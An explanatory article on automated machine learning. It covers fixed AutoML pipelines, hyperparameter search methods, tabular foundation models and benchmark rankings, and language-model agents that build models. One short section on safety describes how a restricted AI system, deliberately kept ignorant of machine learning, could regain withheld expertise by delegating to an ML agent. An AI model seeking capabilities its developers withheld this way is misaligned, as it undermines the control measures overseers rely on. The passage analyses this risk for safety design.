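# Delegating Model Building: Fixed AutoML Pipelines and Language-Model Agents That Do Machine Learning Engineering

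## What is handed over when a model is built automatically

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to do the work of a machine-learning engineer, turning data into a model that makes predictions. A model is a program whose rule is learned from examples instead of written by hand. For instance, an algorithm can use records of past loans to learn how an applicant's history relates to the chance of default. Auto-WEKA, one of the first AutoML tools, appeared in 2013. Tools of its kind search among options that their developers programmed in advance. Language models have since added two other ways to delegate model building. A language model can suggest options to a search program, or it can work as an agent that writes and runs the training code itself.

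Suppose a materials scientist wants to predict the bulk modulus of compounds that nobody has measured yet. A material's bulk modulus is its resistance to compression from all sides. She has a table of 10,000 measurements that lists each compound's chemical formula, crystal structure and bulk modulus. *Benchmarking Materials Property Prediction Methods* (Dunn, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a real table of almost this size, with 10,987 rows, as one of the 13 tasks in its Matbench benchmark. Its values come from density functional theory, a way of computing a material's properties from quantum mechanics, rather than from laboratory measurements. Laboratory data can be much scarcer. The benchmark's table of measured steel strengths has 312 rows.

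### Training, validation and test data

The simplest useful model for this table is a weighted sum. If x₁, x₂ and so on are numerical facts about a compound, such as its density and the average mass of its atoms, the model predicts

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training is the search for weights w that bring the predictions ŷ close to the recorded values y, for instance by minimizing the average of (y − ŷ)² over the rows. Training a neural network has the same purpose, but the network has far more weights and combines them in a more complicated way. Training a tree-based model instead means choosing a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the density above 5?", including their thresholds.

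Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training starts, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate (how far each training step moves a network's weights). The usual way to choose them is to train the model several times with different values and compare the results.

The models must be compared on data they were not trained on, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit the accidents of its training rows, including measurement errors, and then predict badly on other data. This is called overfitting. A model that memorised all 10,000 rows would have no error on them but would be useless for a new compound. So the scientist divides the table, perhaps into 7,000 rows for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. She trains every candidate on the training rows, picks the one with the lowest error on the validation rows, and measures its error once on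 the test rows.

Separate test rows are needed even though the validation rows are also new to the model, because choosing the candidate with the best validation score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose 200 candidates are all equally good and their validation scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The best-scoring candidate will appear, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations better than it is. The test rows played no part in the choice, so the score on them doesn't have this bias. Dunn and colleagues guard against the problem with nested cross-validation, holding out each fifth of a table in turn for testing and making all choices within the remaining 80%.

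Even then, a random split can make the test too easy. If the table has many similar materials made of the same elements, some will land in the training set and others in the test set. Dunn and colleagues describe a study of metallic glasses in which the researchers needed predictions for chemical systems with no data, so they moved whole chemical systems into the test set. Whether the materials scientist should do the same depends on how she plans to use the model, which her table doesn't show.

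### The jobs of a machine-learning engineer

Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, follow the work from the first conversation with the domain expert, who knows the subject but little machine learning, to the report she gets at the end. The first step is framing the problem. If a scientist wants a stiffer coating, someone has to turn that goal into a quantity to predict, such as the bulk modulus or its logarithm (Matbench uses the logarithm). Someone also has to decide whether the model may use the crystal structure, which is unknown for many of the compounds she is interested in. In other fields, framing also includes making the labels. In an example from Karmaker and colleagues, a railway that wants to predict engine failures must first define a failure and then search old sensor records for examples.

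The next step is preparing the data, which takes patience and knowledge of the subject. For the bulk-modulus table, Dunn and colleagues removed entries with an unphysical modulus of zero or less, compounds containing noble gases, and compounds whose computed energy was too high for them to be reasonably stable.

Most models accept only numbers, but a chemical formula is a string of letters and digits. The engineer therefore computes features, which are numerical columns that describe each compound, such as the average electronegativity of its atoms or the spread of their radii. Automatminer, the automatic pipeline that Dunn and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, uses a library of published descriptors to compute these features. It can produce many thousands of columns, and the preset they tested typically keeps between 20 and 200.

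The scientist also hands over the choice of model. Dunn and colleagues compared tree-based models with graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms connected by bonds. The tree-based models had lower errors on small tables, but the networks improved faster as the tables grew and overtook them at around 10,000 rows. Her table is about that size, so a rule of thumb won't help and she should try both.

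Tuning means trying different hyperparameter values for the models still under consideration, and it can take a lot of computing. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) allows 200 trials for most models on a small or medium dataset. Each trial trains one configuration from scratch and scores it on the validation rows.

Engineers rarely use only the best model. Averaging the predictions of several models usually gives a lower error, because different types of model make different mistakes. In stacking, a more elaborate method, another model takes these predictions as input and learns how much weight to give each.

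Finally, the engineer checks the finished model on the test rows, looks for signs that the score is too good to be true, and explains the result to the person who will rely on it. A common fault is a form of label leakage in which a column gives away the answer. For instance, the shear modulus comes out of the same calculation as the bulk modulus. A model that uses the shear modulus to predict the bulk modulus may score well but be useless for a new compound, for which neither number exists. Matbench avoids this by deleting every column except the structure and the target.

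### Three kinds of delegate

A fixed AutoML pipeline takes over the middle of this list. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes AutoGluon, an open-source tool from Amazon, and shows a complete run in three lines of code. The caller supplies the data files and the name of the column to predict. The software works out the type of each column and whether the task is to predict a number or a category. It then splits the data, trains six types of model in an order its developers fixed, and combines them. Tuning and multi-layer stacking are options the caller can switch on.

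The developers supply the machine-learning knowledge, which they have already built into the code. The caller needs to know what to predict and whether future compounds will resemble the ones in her table. She also has to notice how generic rules affect her data. The 2020 version of AutoGluon discards columns of non-numeric values that don't repeat, on the assumption that they are identifiers such as user IDs. A column of chemical formulas closely fits that description, so the tool may discard the chemical information unless someone first turns the formulas into features, as Automatminer does.

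A language model can supply some of that subject knowledge from inside a fixed loop. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for making features. The language model, the proposer, receives a description of the dataset and suggests new columns. The program adds them to the table, trains an ordinary model on it and uses scoring code, the evaluator, to record the effect on the validation score. It keeps the most useful columns and includes the results in the next round of prompts. Older feature tools apply a preset list of operations (add, divide, take the logarithm) without regard to what the columns mean, whereas a language model can suggest a ratio because it makes chemical sense.

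Sergazinov and colleagues give the language model a different role. Their coding agent writes alternative pieces of code for one family of models, such as different preprocessing steps or training procedures, with at most 64 for each type of task. A classical search algorithm then chooses among these pieces for each new table, and the agent is never given the table. Both systems need a proposer that can suggest candidates worth trying, but the proposer does not choose the winner in either system. The caller still has to frame the problem and judge the result.

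An ML agent receives a goal, the data and a computer to work on. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes a bare version. A language model starts in a folder that holds the data, looks through the files, writes training code, runs it and fixes what breaks, in a single session that can last 24 hours. The language model itself decides how to split the rows, which features to compute, which models to try and when to stop tuning. Earlier systems such as AIDE left more of this work to a scaffold, an outer program that ran the code and chose which attempt the language model should revise next.

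Given the materials table, an agent could parse the formulas, write a graph neural network and average its predictions with those of a tree-based model, even if no developer had planned for a table of crystals. The agent now needs broad knowledge of machine learning, and the caller needs less than before, at least until she has to check the work. She also gives up some predictability, because an agent may run any code it can write, whereas AutoGluon may train only six types of model, which anyone can look up.

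One of these delegates can use another as a tool. *MLZero* (2025) describes an agent system whose tool register lists AutoGluon as best for tables, weak on language tasks and unable to handle images. Someone who gives a table to such a system is delegating to an agent, even if a fixed pipeline does the training.

### How much the early tools left to people

Karmaker and colleagues proposed a seven-level scale that classifies AutoML tools by which of the engineer's tasks they automate.

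| Level | What the software does | Example in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people program everything by hand | Python, Java, C++ |
| 1 | Runs one learning algorithm | A library for support vector machines |
| 2 | Trains models and, as a separate step, helps to compare and tune them | WEKA, scikit-learn |
| 3 | Chooses and tunes models in one joint search | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also makes features | MLBazaar |
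| 5 | Also builds the labels and the training and test sets | ComposeML together with a Level 4 tool |
| 6 | Also frames the problem and reports the results | None |

Most tools of the time belonged in Levels 1 to 4. A Level 4 tool would help the materials scientist with features, models and tuning, but she, or an engineer she hired, would still have to decide what to predict, which rows to test on and how to interpret the results. The authors list data cleaning as one of the jobs but do not include it in any level, so even with a Level 6 tool, someone might still have to remove the impossible moduli first.

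Kalyan Veeramachaneni, a co-author, thought that framing the prediction problem was the hardest job to automate. He told Zewe (2021), in *3 Questions*, that software can list the prediction tasks a dataset allows and offer them to an expert, but that choosing one that serves the expert's purpose takes someone who knows the field.

Language-model agents may take over some of the framing from the user, since they accept a goal in ordinary words and can ask what the user meant. There is still little evidence on how well they do this. Brilliantov and colleagues test their agents mainly on MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the prediction site Kaggle, where the organisers have already chosen the target, the data and the score. *Data Agents* (2026) offers a newer scale, from L0 to L5, modelled on the levels of driving automation and based largely on how much human supervision a system needs.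 A system can need little supervision without covering more of the jobs. For example, AutoGluon can run overnight unattended, but the user still has to frame the problem.

### Why the choice matters for safety

Some AI safety proposals involve restricted systems, which are capable AI systems that developers deliberately keep ignorant of certain subjects, such as machine learning, humans or the systems themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on advanced systems that contain no models of human beings. A system without knowledge of machine learning may still need predictive models for its work, for example to design materials. The obvious solution is to let it send a table to a tool and get back a trained model. If the tool is a fixed pipeline, the system gains little beyond the model. If the tool is an ML agent, the system has access to a capable machine-learning engineer and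 can request the expertise that its developers withheld.

A fixed AutoML pipeline and a language-model agent can look identical to the caller, because each takes a table and returns a model. Does delegating model building to an "automated" tool now mean delegating it to a general agent?

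## Handing the job to a fixed AutoML pipeline

To use a fixed pipeline, the materials scientist supplies her table, the name of the column to predict, an error metric and a time limit. In root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, one miss of 50 gigapascals counts as much as 25 misses of 10, while in mean absolute error it counts as much as five. RMSE is the better choice if a single bad prediction could ruin an expensive experiment.

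After preparing and splitting the data, the software repeatedly picks an algorithm and its hyperparameters, trains the model, scores it on the validation rows and records the result, until the time runs out. It then combines some of the best models and returns an object that makes predictions, usually with a ranking of all the models it tried.

### The search problem

The developers of Auto-WEKA called this problem combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. The goal is to find the algorithm A* and settings λ* with the lowest average validation loss:

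(A*, λ*) = arg min (1/K) · Σᵢ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), over all A in 𝒜 and all λ in Λ(A)

Here 𝒜 is the list of algorithms in the tool, and Λ(A) is the set of hyperparameter values it allows for algorithm A. The tool splits the data into training and validation rows K times. For split i, it trains A with settings λ on the training rows Tᵢ and measures the loss L, such as the RMSE, on the validation rows Vᵢ. The earlier example used a single split, so K = 1. Five-fold cross-validation (K = 5) gives a less noisy estimate but needs five training runs per candidate.

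The tool has to train a candidate to compute its loss. Suppose it offers four algorithms, each with five hyperparameters that can take five values. That makes 4 × 5⁵ = 12,500 candidates, or 62,500 training runs with five-fold cross-validation. At a minute per run, trying them all would take 43 days. The methods below differ in how they choose which candidates to train and for how long.

### Random search and TPE

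Random search draws each candidate independently from the allowed values. If 5% of the search space is good enough, the chance that at least one of n draws lands there is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95% for 60 draws. Random search also beats a regular grid when only some hyperparameters matter. A 5 × 5 grid over learning rate and tree depth tests only five learning rates in 25 runs, whereas 25 random draws test 25. However, random search doesn't use earlier results to choose later candidates.

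The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) does use them. It starts with some random trials (20 in the experiments of Sergazinov and colleagues, who used the version in Optuna, an open-source tuning library). It then sorts the trials by validation loss and puts the best fraction, γ, into a good group and the rest into a bad group. Next, it estimates the density of tried values across the search space, ℓ(λ) for the good group and g(λ) for the bad group. For a numerical hyperparameter, it places a small bell curve on each tried value and adds the curves up. For a categorical one, it counts how often each category occurs. TPE draws several new settings from ℓ, trains a model with the one that has the highest ratio ℓ/g, adds the result to the list of trials and repeats.

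Bayes' rule explains the use of the ratio. The estimated probability that a setting λ belongs in the good group is

P(good | λ) = γℓ(λ) / [γℓ(λ) + (1 − γ)g(λ)]

and this rises with ℓ/g. Suppose 5 of 20 trials are in the good group, so γ = 0.25. If ℓ is four times g near a learning rate of 0.001, a new trial there has an estimated 57% chance of being good. If ℓ is half of g near 0.1, the chance there is 14%.

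"Tree-structured" refers to search spaces with branches. For instance, the number of layers is a setting only if the algorithm is a neural network, so TPE estimates its density only from trials that used a network. The version that Sergazinov and colleagues used also treats each hyperparameter separately, which can be a weakness. If a high learning rate works only with strong regularisation and a low one only with weak regularisation, the separate densities will show two good learning rates and two good regularisation strengths, but not which ones belong together.

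### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) can represent such pairings. It keeps a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, over the numerical hyperparameters and moves it toward good settings. The Gaussian has a mean m (the current best guess), a step size σ (how far from the mean to look) and a covariance matrix C (the shape of the region to look in). In each round, CMA-ES draws a small population of candidates

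λₖ = m + σyₖ, where yₖ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance C

and trains and ranks them. The mean then moves to a weighted average of the better candidates, with more weight on the best. The matrix C changes so that the directions of successful steps become more likely:

C ← (1 − c)C + c · Σᵢ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

In this update, the sum runs over the better candidates, wᵢ are their weights and c is a small learning rate. The full algorithm adds a term for the path the mean has taken over several rounds. If candidates that combine high learning rates with strong regularisation do well, the distribution of candidates stretches in the direction where both increase. The step size grows when successive moves of the mean point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out, which usually happens near an optimum.

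CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so one very bad score doesn't distort the update. But the settings it searches over must be numerical, and there is no halfway point between a random forest and a neural network. A tool therefore has to choose the algorithm another way and use CMA-ES to tune that algorithm's numerical settings.

### Successive halving

Random search, TPE and CMA-ES decide what to train. Successive halving saves time by stopping poor candidates early. It gives every candidate a small training budget, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more and repeats. A unit of budget could be a pass through the data, a number of trees or a share of the rows. Despite the name, tools often keep a third of the candidates at each stage, or rung. With 81 candidates and a factor of 3, the schedule is:

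| Rung | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units if each rung starts training from scratch, or 297 if the tool can save partly trained models and continue from there. Training all 81 candidates for 81 units each would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as much as the 405.

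The saving depends on early scores predicting later ones. A network with a low learning rate may score poorly after one unit of training and be the best after 81, but successive halving will have discarded it by then. Hyperband, an extension of the method, reduces this risk by running several schedules, which range from starting many candidates on tiny budgets to starting a few on larger budgets.

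### Ensembles in Auto-sklearn, AutoGluon and H2O

By the end of a search, the tool has trained dozens of models, and combining their predictions can give a more accurate result than keeping only one model. For example, if a compound's bulk modulus is 100 gigapascals and two models predict 110 and 94, their average of 102 is closer than either prediction.

A common way to choose the weights is greedy selection. Sergazinov and colleagues train 100 random configurations for each search space (20 on large datasets), then build the ensemble one model at a time, always adding the model that most reduces the validation error of the averaged predictions. A model can be added more than once, and its weight is its share of the picks. If ten steps pick a neural network five times, a boosted-tree model three times and a random forest twice, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This takes no further training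 because the tool has already stored every model's predictions for the validation rows. But it uses those rows for yet another choice, so the validation score becomes a little more optimistic.

Auto-sklearn uses this greedy method on combinations of preprocessing steps and shallow models (those other than deep networks), and searches over both. AutoGluon focuses more on the ensemble. It doesn't search over preprocessing, but its library now ranges from tree-based models to deep networks and pretrained models. When it stacks models in layers, the predictions that one layer passes to the next for a training row must come from models that didn't train on that row. Otherwise the next layer would learn to rely on whichever model had memorised the training labels.

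H2O AutoML trains a set of preset models, runs random searches over preset ranges and fits stacked ensembles to the results. *LightAutoDS-Tab* (Lapin, Hromov and colleagues, 2025) describes both H2O and AutoGluon as tools that generally rely on predefined search spaces and routines.

Mixing different kinds of model seems worthwhile. In Sergazinov and colleagues' comparison on 45 datasets, AutoGluon's mixed ensemble outperformed every single-family ensemble, including those from families whose search spaces a language model had widened.

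### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search optimises the structure of a network. Each candidate specifies the number, type and width of the layers and the connections between them. Training thousands of candidates from scratch takes a lot of computation, so some methods train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. The candidates share its weights, so these methods can roughly score each one without training it separately.

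The candidates are still built from parts that developers have programmed. AutoKeras, for example, assembles networks from its own library of components, and Auto-PyTorch varies the layer shapes, activation functions and regularisation of one family of networks. Such a search can find a combination of these parts that nobody has tried before.

### Tabular foundation models

For ordinary tables, a newer approach called a tabular foundation model removes most of the search. This is a neural network that its developers train once, usually on artificial tables, and that can then make predictions on a new table without further training. It takes the table's labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels. TabPFN introduced the approach, and TabICL extended it to larger tables.

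For each pretraining table, a program draws a random causal graph, in which each node's value is a noisy random function of the nodes that point to it. The program turns some nodes into columns and one into the target, fills in the rows, and hides the target in some of them. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of the hidden values. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe for TabICLv2, whose first stage has 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, for a total of 32 million tables of 1,024 rows.

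A network that does well on this task has to approximate a particular formula. Let D be the labelled rows, x* a new row, y* its unknown label and φ a process that could have generated the table. The best possible prediction is

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

It averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each process by how well it explains the labelled rows. An AutoML search does something similar by training a few dozen candidates and giving the best ones the most weight. This average is impossible to compute exactly for any realistic range of processes, but the pretrained network can approximate it in a single forward pass, which means running the input through the network once.

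TabICL divides this pass into three stages. The first represents each value in the context of the other values in its column, the second compresses each row into a single vector, and the third compares the vector of each new row with those of the labelled rows. The compression saves a lot of computing because the last stage handles one vector per row instead of one per cell. When the scientist calls the "fit" function, the software mainly stores her rows as context. These models often run several passes with the columns in different orders and average the results. TabPFN-3.5 runs eight passes by default.

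The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN-3.5's developers recommend it for up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, so the bulk-modulus table would fit easily once the scientist has turned her formulas and crystal structures into columns.

### Standing on TabArena

TabArena is a public benchmark for models of tabular data, and its maintainers update it as new models appear. Of its 51 datasets, 38 are for predicting categories and 13 for predicting numbers. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the maintainers selected them from 1,053 candidates. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes the benchmark's safeguards, which include nested cross-validation and repeated runs to reduce the role of chance.

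TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000. A model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

*Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) reports the official leaderboard of 16 November 2026, which has 109 entries for 59 models. The twelve best entries all use default settings without tuning. The foundation model LimiX-2-1016 leads with an Elo of 1998, 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular. Seldon, the paper's own model, is fourth with 1904. Its 95% confidence interval overlaps those of the three entries above it, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

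The gap to older methods is much larger. In the full ranking that Cheng and colleagues published on 31 October, TabPFN-3.5 was fourth with a score of 1859 and TabICLv2 was sixteenth with 1561. The best conventional model, RealMLP, was 21st with 1476 after tuning and ensembling. RealMLP is a neural network trained from scratch on each table.

These lists rank individual models and leave out AutoML systems. For a comparison with AutoGluon, the best evidence comes from Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*. Their table includes these results:

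| Entry | Elo | Median training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default | 1866 | 1.8 s |
| AutoGluon 1.6, "extreme" preset, 4-hour limit | 1737 | 11.6 s |
| TabICLv2, default | 1565 | 0.7 s |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 2,951 s |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 417 s |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1362 | 417 s |
| LightGBM, default | 1178 | 2.0 s |

The three LightGBM rows show how much the older pipeline improves the score. Tuning adds 184 points and ensembling another 42, but training takes about 200 times as long. TabPFN-3.5, without any tuning, scores far higher than the tuned and ensembled LightGBM. AutoGluon comes closer to TabPFN-3.5, but part of its score may come from the foundation models its library now includes.

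Jäger and colleagues work for Prior Labs, the company that sells TabPFN, and the team includes several creators of TabArena and the lead author of AutoGluon. They remeasured the foundation models' running times after removing overheads from the benchmark's code, but used the existing times for the tree-based models and RealMLP. These facts are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred points, especially since competing companies' models have similar leads on the later leaderboard, but they are a reason for caution about small differences, such as the 129 points between TabPFN-3.5 and AutoGluon.

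### Where searching still pays

TabArena results may overstate how well these models would work for the materials scientist. If she wants predictions for chemical systems that are missing from her table, her test data will come from different groups than her training data. Jäger and colleagues also used BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such grouped splits and splits in which the test rows come later in time. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but tuned and ensembled neural networks still did best on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. Among datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the older methods on grouped and temporal data. Jäger and colleagues gave it the group identifier on some of the grouped datasets, which differs slightly from the benchmark's procedure.

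A foundation model's accuracy also depends on how closely a table resembles the artificial ones from its pretraining. Angebault and colleagues built small tests of this. In one, the answer depends on whether the number of ones across eight columns of zeros and ones is odd or even, with 5% of the labels flipped. The best possible accuracy is 95.4%. Seldon reached it, but Kumo-Tabular, which ranked above Seldon on TabArena, got 67.4%, and most of the other models did worse. Seldon's developers chose the tests, so the results are weak evidence that Seldon is better, but they do show that a highly ranked model can miss a rule that an extra column counting the ones would make obvious.

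Prior Labs lets companies evaluate the TabPFN-3.5 weights but requires a commercial licence to use the model or its outputs in production.

None of these models is an agent. They take no instructions in words, write no code, call no tools, and output only a prediction for each row, sometimes with a range of uncertainty. Prior Labs also sells a "Thinking" mode that uses more computation on each table and scores 1910 in the same comparison. The company keeps the method secret but says it involves no language model or internet search. So, at least for ordinary tables, a caller can get excellent predictions without using a general agent.

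### What stays outside the search space

A fixed tool can't reframe the problem. If the scientist needs a scratch-resistant coating but asks the tool to predict bulk modulus, it will do that as well as it can, even if hardness would have been the better target.

The pipeline also makes only the features its developers planned for. A tool may split a date into year, month and weekday because someone wrote a rule for dates. Without a rule for chemical formulas, it can't compute the average electronegativity of a compound's atoms. A tool that accepts only flat tables can't try a graph neural network on her crystals. Given more time, the tool only searches the same set of options more thoroughly.

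The developers apply their machine-learning knowledge when they choose the algorithms, hyperparameter ranges, default values and rules for preparing the data. For a foundation model, they apply much of it in writing the program that generates the artificial tables. Cheng and colleagues started from TabICLv2 and changed only that program, for instance to produce more varied relationships between columns, which raised the regression rating by 228 Elo points.

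A caller with the source code of an open tool can read nearly all of this knowledge, including the algorithms, the ranges and the rules for when to skip a model. If she can only send tables and receive results, she learns much less. When the tool returns only the name of the best of the 12,500 candidates in the earlier example, she gets at most 14 bits of information, because 14 yes-or-no questions can pick out one of 16,384 options. A full ranking with scores would tell her more, and by sending many tables she could also work out which algorithms suit which kinds of data. She would still learn only about options already on the list, and the tool can't explain why one works or write a new one.

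The methods of foundation models are harder to inspect. Someone who downloads TabPFN-3.5 can apply its learning procedure to any table, but cannot simply read that procedure from the model's 220 million weights. Users can inspect even less when a hosted service returns only predictions. Neuralk-AI, the company behind Seldon, offers its strongest model, Seldon+, only in this form and does not disclose its size or configuration.

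## Putting a language model inside a fixed search loop

A fixed pipeline treats a table of bulk moduli exactly like a table of house prices, because its code contains nothing about chemistry or housing. A language model's training text covers both. Developers can use that knowledge without handing over the whole job by writing the search loop as ordinary code and calling a language model at one step:

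1. The program fills a template with a description of the task, the permitted options and the results so far, and sends it to the language model.
2. The language model replies in a required format, for instance with a set of hyperparameter values.
3. The program checks the reply, trains a model accordingly and records its validation score.
4. The program goes back to the first step until the budget runs out, then returns the best model it has trained.

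The language model can't run anything itself or decide when to stop. Besides suggesting hyperparameter values, it can predict scores, write features, rewrite a network's architecture or draw up the options for a classical optimiser.

### Suggesting settings

Suppose the materials scientist is tuning boosted trees. The prompt gives a range for each hyperparameter, such as 0.001 to 0.3 for the learning rate, and lists the error of every earlier trial. The language model might suggest a learning rate of 0.05 and a depth of 6. The program then trains a model with those settings and scores it.

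Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compare this with classical optimisers such as CMA-ES. A classical optimiser stores what it has learned about the task in its own parameters θ and updates them after every trial:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Here x is a candidate, y is its score and U is the update rule. In CMA-ES, θ consists of the mean, the step size and the covariance matrix. A language model's weights θ stay the same throughout the search, and only the prompt c changes:

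xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ)

The language model can therefore make a sensible first guess, whereas the classical optimiser starts with no information about the task. But the language model never fits anything to the task, so it has to find the pattern in the list of trials again each time it replies.

Redko and colleagues tested how language models use that list. They scored ten random points on a simple two-dimensional function, then asked the model for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt told the model to act as a Bayesian optimiser. Staying near the best point works if that point is already in a good region, but otherwise the search can get stuck.

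A good first guess may also come from something simpler than the language model. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, ran a language-model adviser on eight tabular datasets, five times each. The adviser's first trial was a random forest with default settings that the developers had written into the loop, and the program scored it before calling the language model. That trial had a mean cross-validation accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. The language model's own suggestions raised cross-validation accuracy by 0.40 percentage points over the 12-evaluation budget but did not improve accuracy on held-out test data. When random search started from the same default, the adviser led by 0.20 points after two evaluations and trailed by 0.37 after twelve.

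On seven of the eight datasets, the default, the adviser and the classical methods were about equally accurate. On the eighth, vehicle, random search reached a test accuracy of 82.4%, while the adviser stayed at 73.3%, close to the default's 73.5%. The adviser was Claude Haiku, a small model, and the result on vehicle varied when the researchers tried six other models. For ordinary tables, it seems wise to try a classical search from a good default before paying for a language model.

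### Predicting scores with LLAMBO

Bayesian optimisation uses a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, to predict how well untried settings will do. For each setting λ, the surrogate gives a predicted loss μ(λ) and an uncertainty σ(λ). An acquisition function combines the two to choose the next trial. One common version picks the setting with the lowest value of

μ(λ) − κσ(λ)

where κ controls how much the search favours uncertain settings. Suppose setting A has a predicted loss of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and B has a predicted loss of 0.52 with an uncertainty of 0.05. With κ = 2, A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.42, so the program tries B, which looks slightly worse but could turn out much better.

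The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts similar scores for nearby settings and is less certain about settings far from those already tried. LLAMBO, which Liu, Astorga and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model instead. According to *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the language model suggests the first trials from a description of the dataset and the model being tuned, proposes later candidates, and predicts their scores from the earlier results.

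After three trials, a Gaussian process has little data to work from, whereas a language model may already have learned that a very high learning rate tends to ruin training. However, the acquisition function needs an accurate σ. If the language model is overconfident, the program will neglect regions that deserve a trial. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models estimated their own uncertainty poorly. The reproduction study mainly used Llama 3.1 70B in place of the original GPT-3.5, and Rodrigues and colleagues report that its language-model surrogate did worse than Gaussian processes and SMAC, a classical method that uses a random forest as its surrogate.

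### Proposing features that must earn their place

CAAFE, which Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced in 2023, works much like the feature loop described earlier. A language model writes code for new columns, and the program keeps them only if the validation score improves.

Dong and colleagues tested CAAFE alongside their own feature generator. They trained boosted trees on each method's features and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. In their Balance dataset, each row gives the weights on the two arms of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the label records which way the scale tips, which depends on weight times distance. CAAFE's features raised the AUC from 0.908 to 1.000. Deep Feature Synthesis, an older tool that combines columns with preset operations,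 reached 0.989, so even here the language model's knowledge of physics added little compared with multiplying columns without regard to their meaning.

CAAFE's features slightly lowered the AUC on a few datasets, including one about heart disease, where it fell from 0.915 to 0.909. Validation doesn't prevent this entirely, because some useless columns will pass by luck.

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, use validation data to set the language model's influence by degrees. Their method, Statsformer, asks a language model once for a relevance score vⱼ for each feature. In a linear model, it turns the scores into penalties on the features' weights:

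wⱼ(α) = (vⱼ + ε)^(−α)

The small constant ε avoids division by zero, and α controls how much the program relies on the scores. Suppose the language model scores average electronegativity at 0.9 and the year of measurement at 0.1. With α = 1, the penalties are about 1.1 and 10, so the year needs much stronger support from the data to influence the prediction. With α = 0, both penalties are 1 and the scores have no effect.

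Statsformer trains several types of model with several values of α, always including zero, and chooses the mixture that best predicts rows left out of their training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this mixture is no worse than the best possible mixture of the candidates, apart from a statistical error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n rows. Since some candidates ignore the language model, bad advice can do only limited harm if there is enough data.

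### Rewriting architectures

The neural architecture searches described earlier assemble networks from parts that developers have already programmed, whereas a language model can write new parts. EvoPrompting (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) uses a language model in an evolutionary search for architectures. The search program keeps a population of networks written as code and gives the language model some of the better ones as parents. The language model writes a child that combines or changes them. The program then trains the child, scores it and decides whether it can become a parent in later rounds.

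Each child contains both a structure and numbers, such as the layer widths and the learning rate, so a promising structure can lose to a mediocre one just because the language model chose its numbers badly. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) tests a remedy in which the language model writes only the structure and CMA-ES tunes the numbers before the program compares candidates. In one experiment, the candidates were optimisation algorithms instead of networks, and each had to minimise a hidden two-dimensional function. The combination reached losses up to many orders of magnitude lower than those of a language model that chose both.

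### Designing the search space once

Sergazinov and colleagues build agentic search spaces, in which a language model writes the options before the search begins and takes no part in the search itself. For a neural network, the agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.8) writes alternatives for five modules and tests them on synthetic data. The modules are preprocessing, embedding (how the network represents each column), architecture, training and inference. For one simple network, it wrote 61 alternatives for regression. Each module then becomes a categorical hyperparameter that TPE tunes alongside numerical ones such as the learning rate.

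The enlarged spaces improved performance by 0.6% on average over 45 datasets, and by 2.0% on small and medium regression datasets. But RealMLP, whose developers had already tuned its defaults on many datasets, got 0.8% worse on medium and large classification datasets when tuned as a single model.

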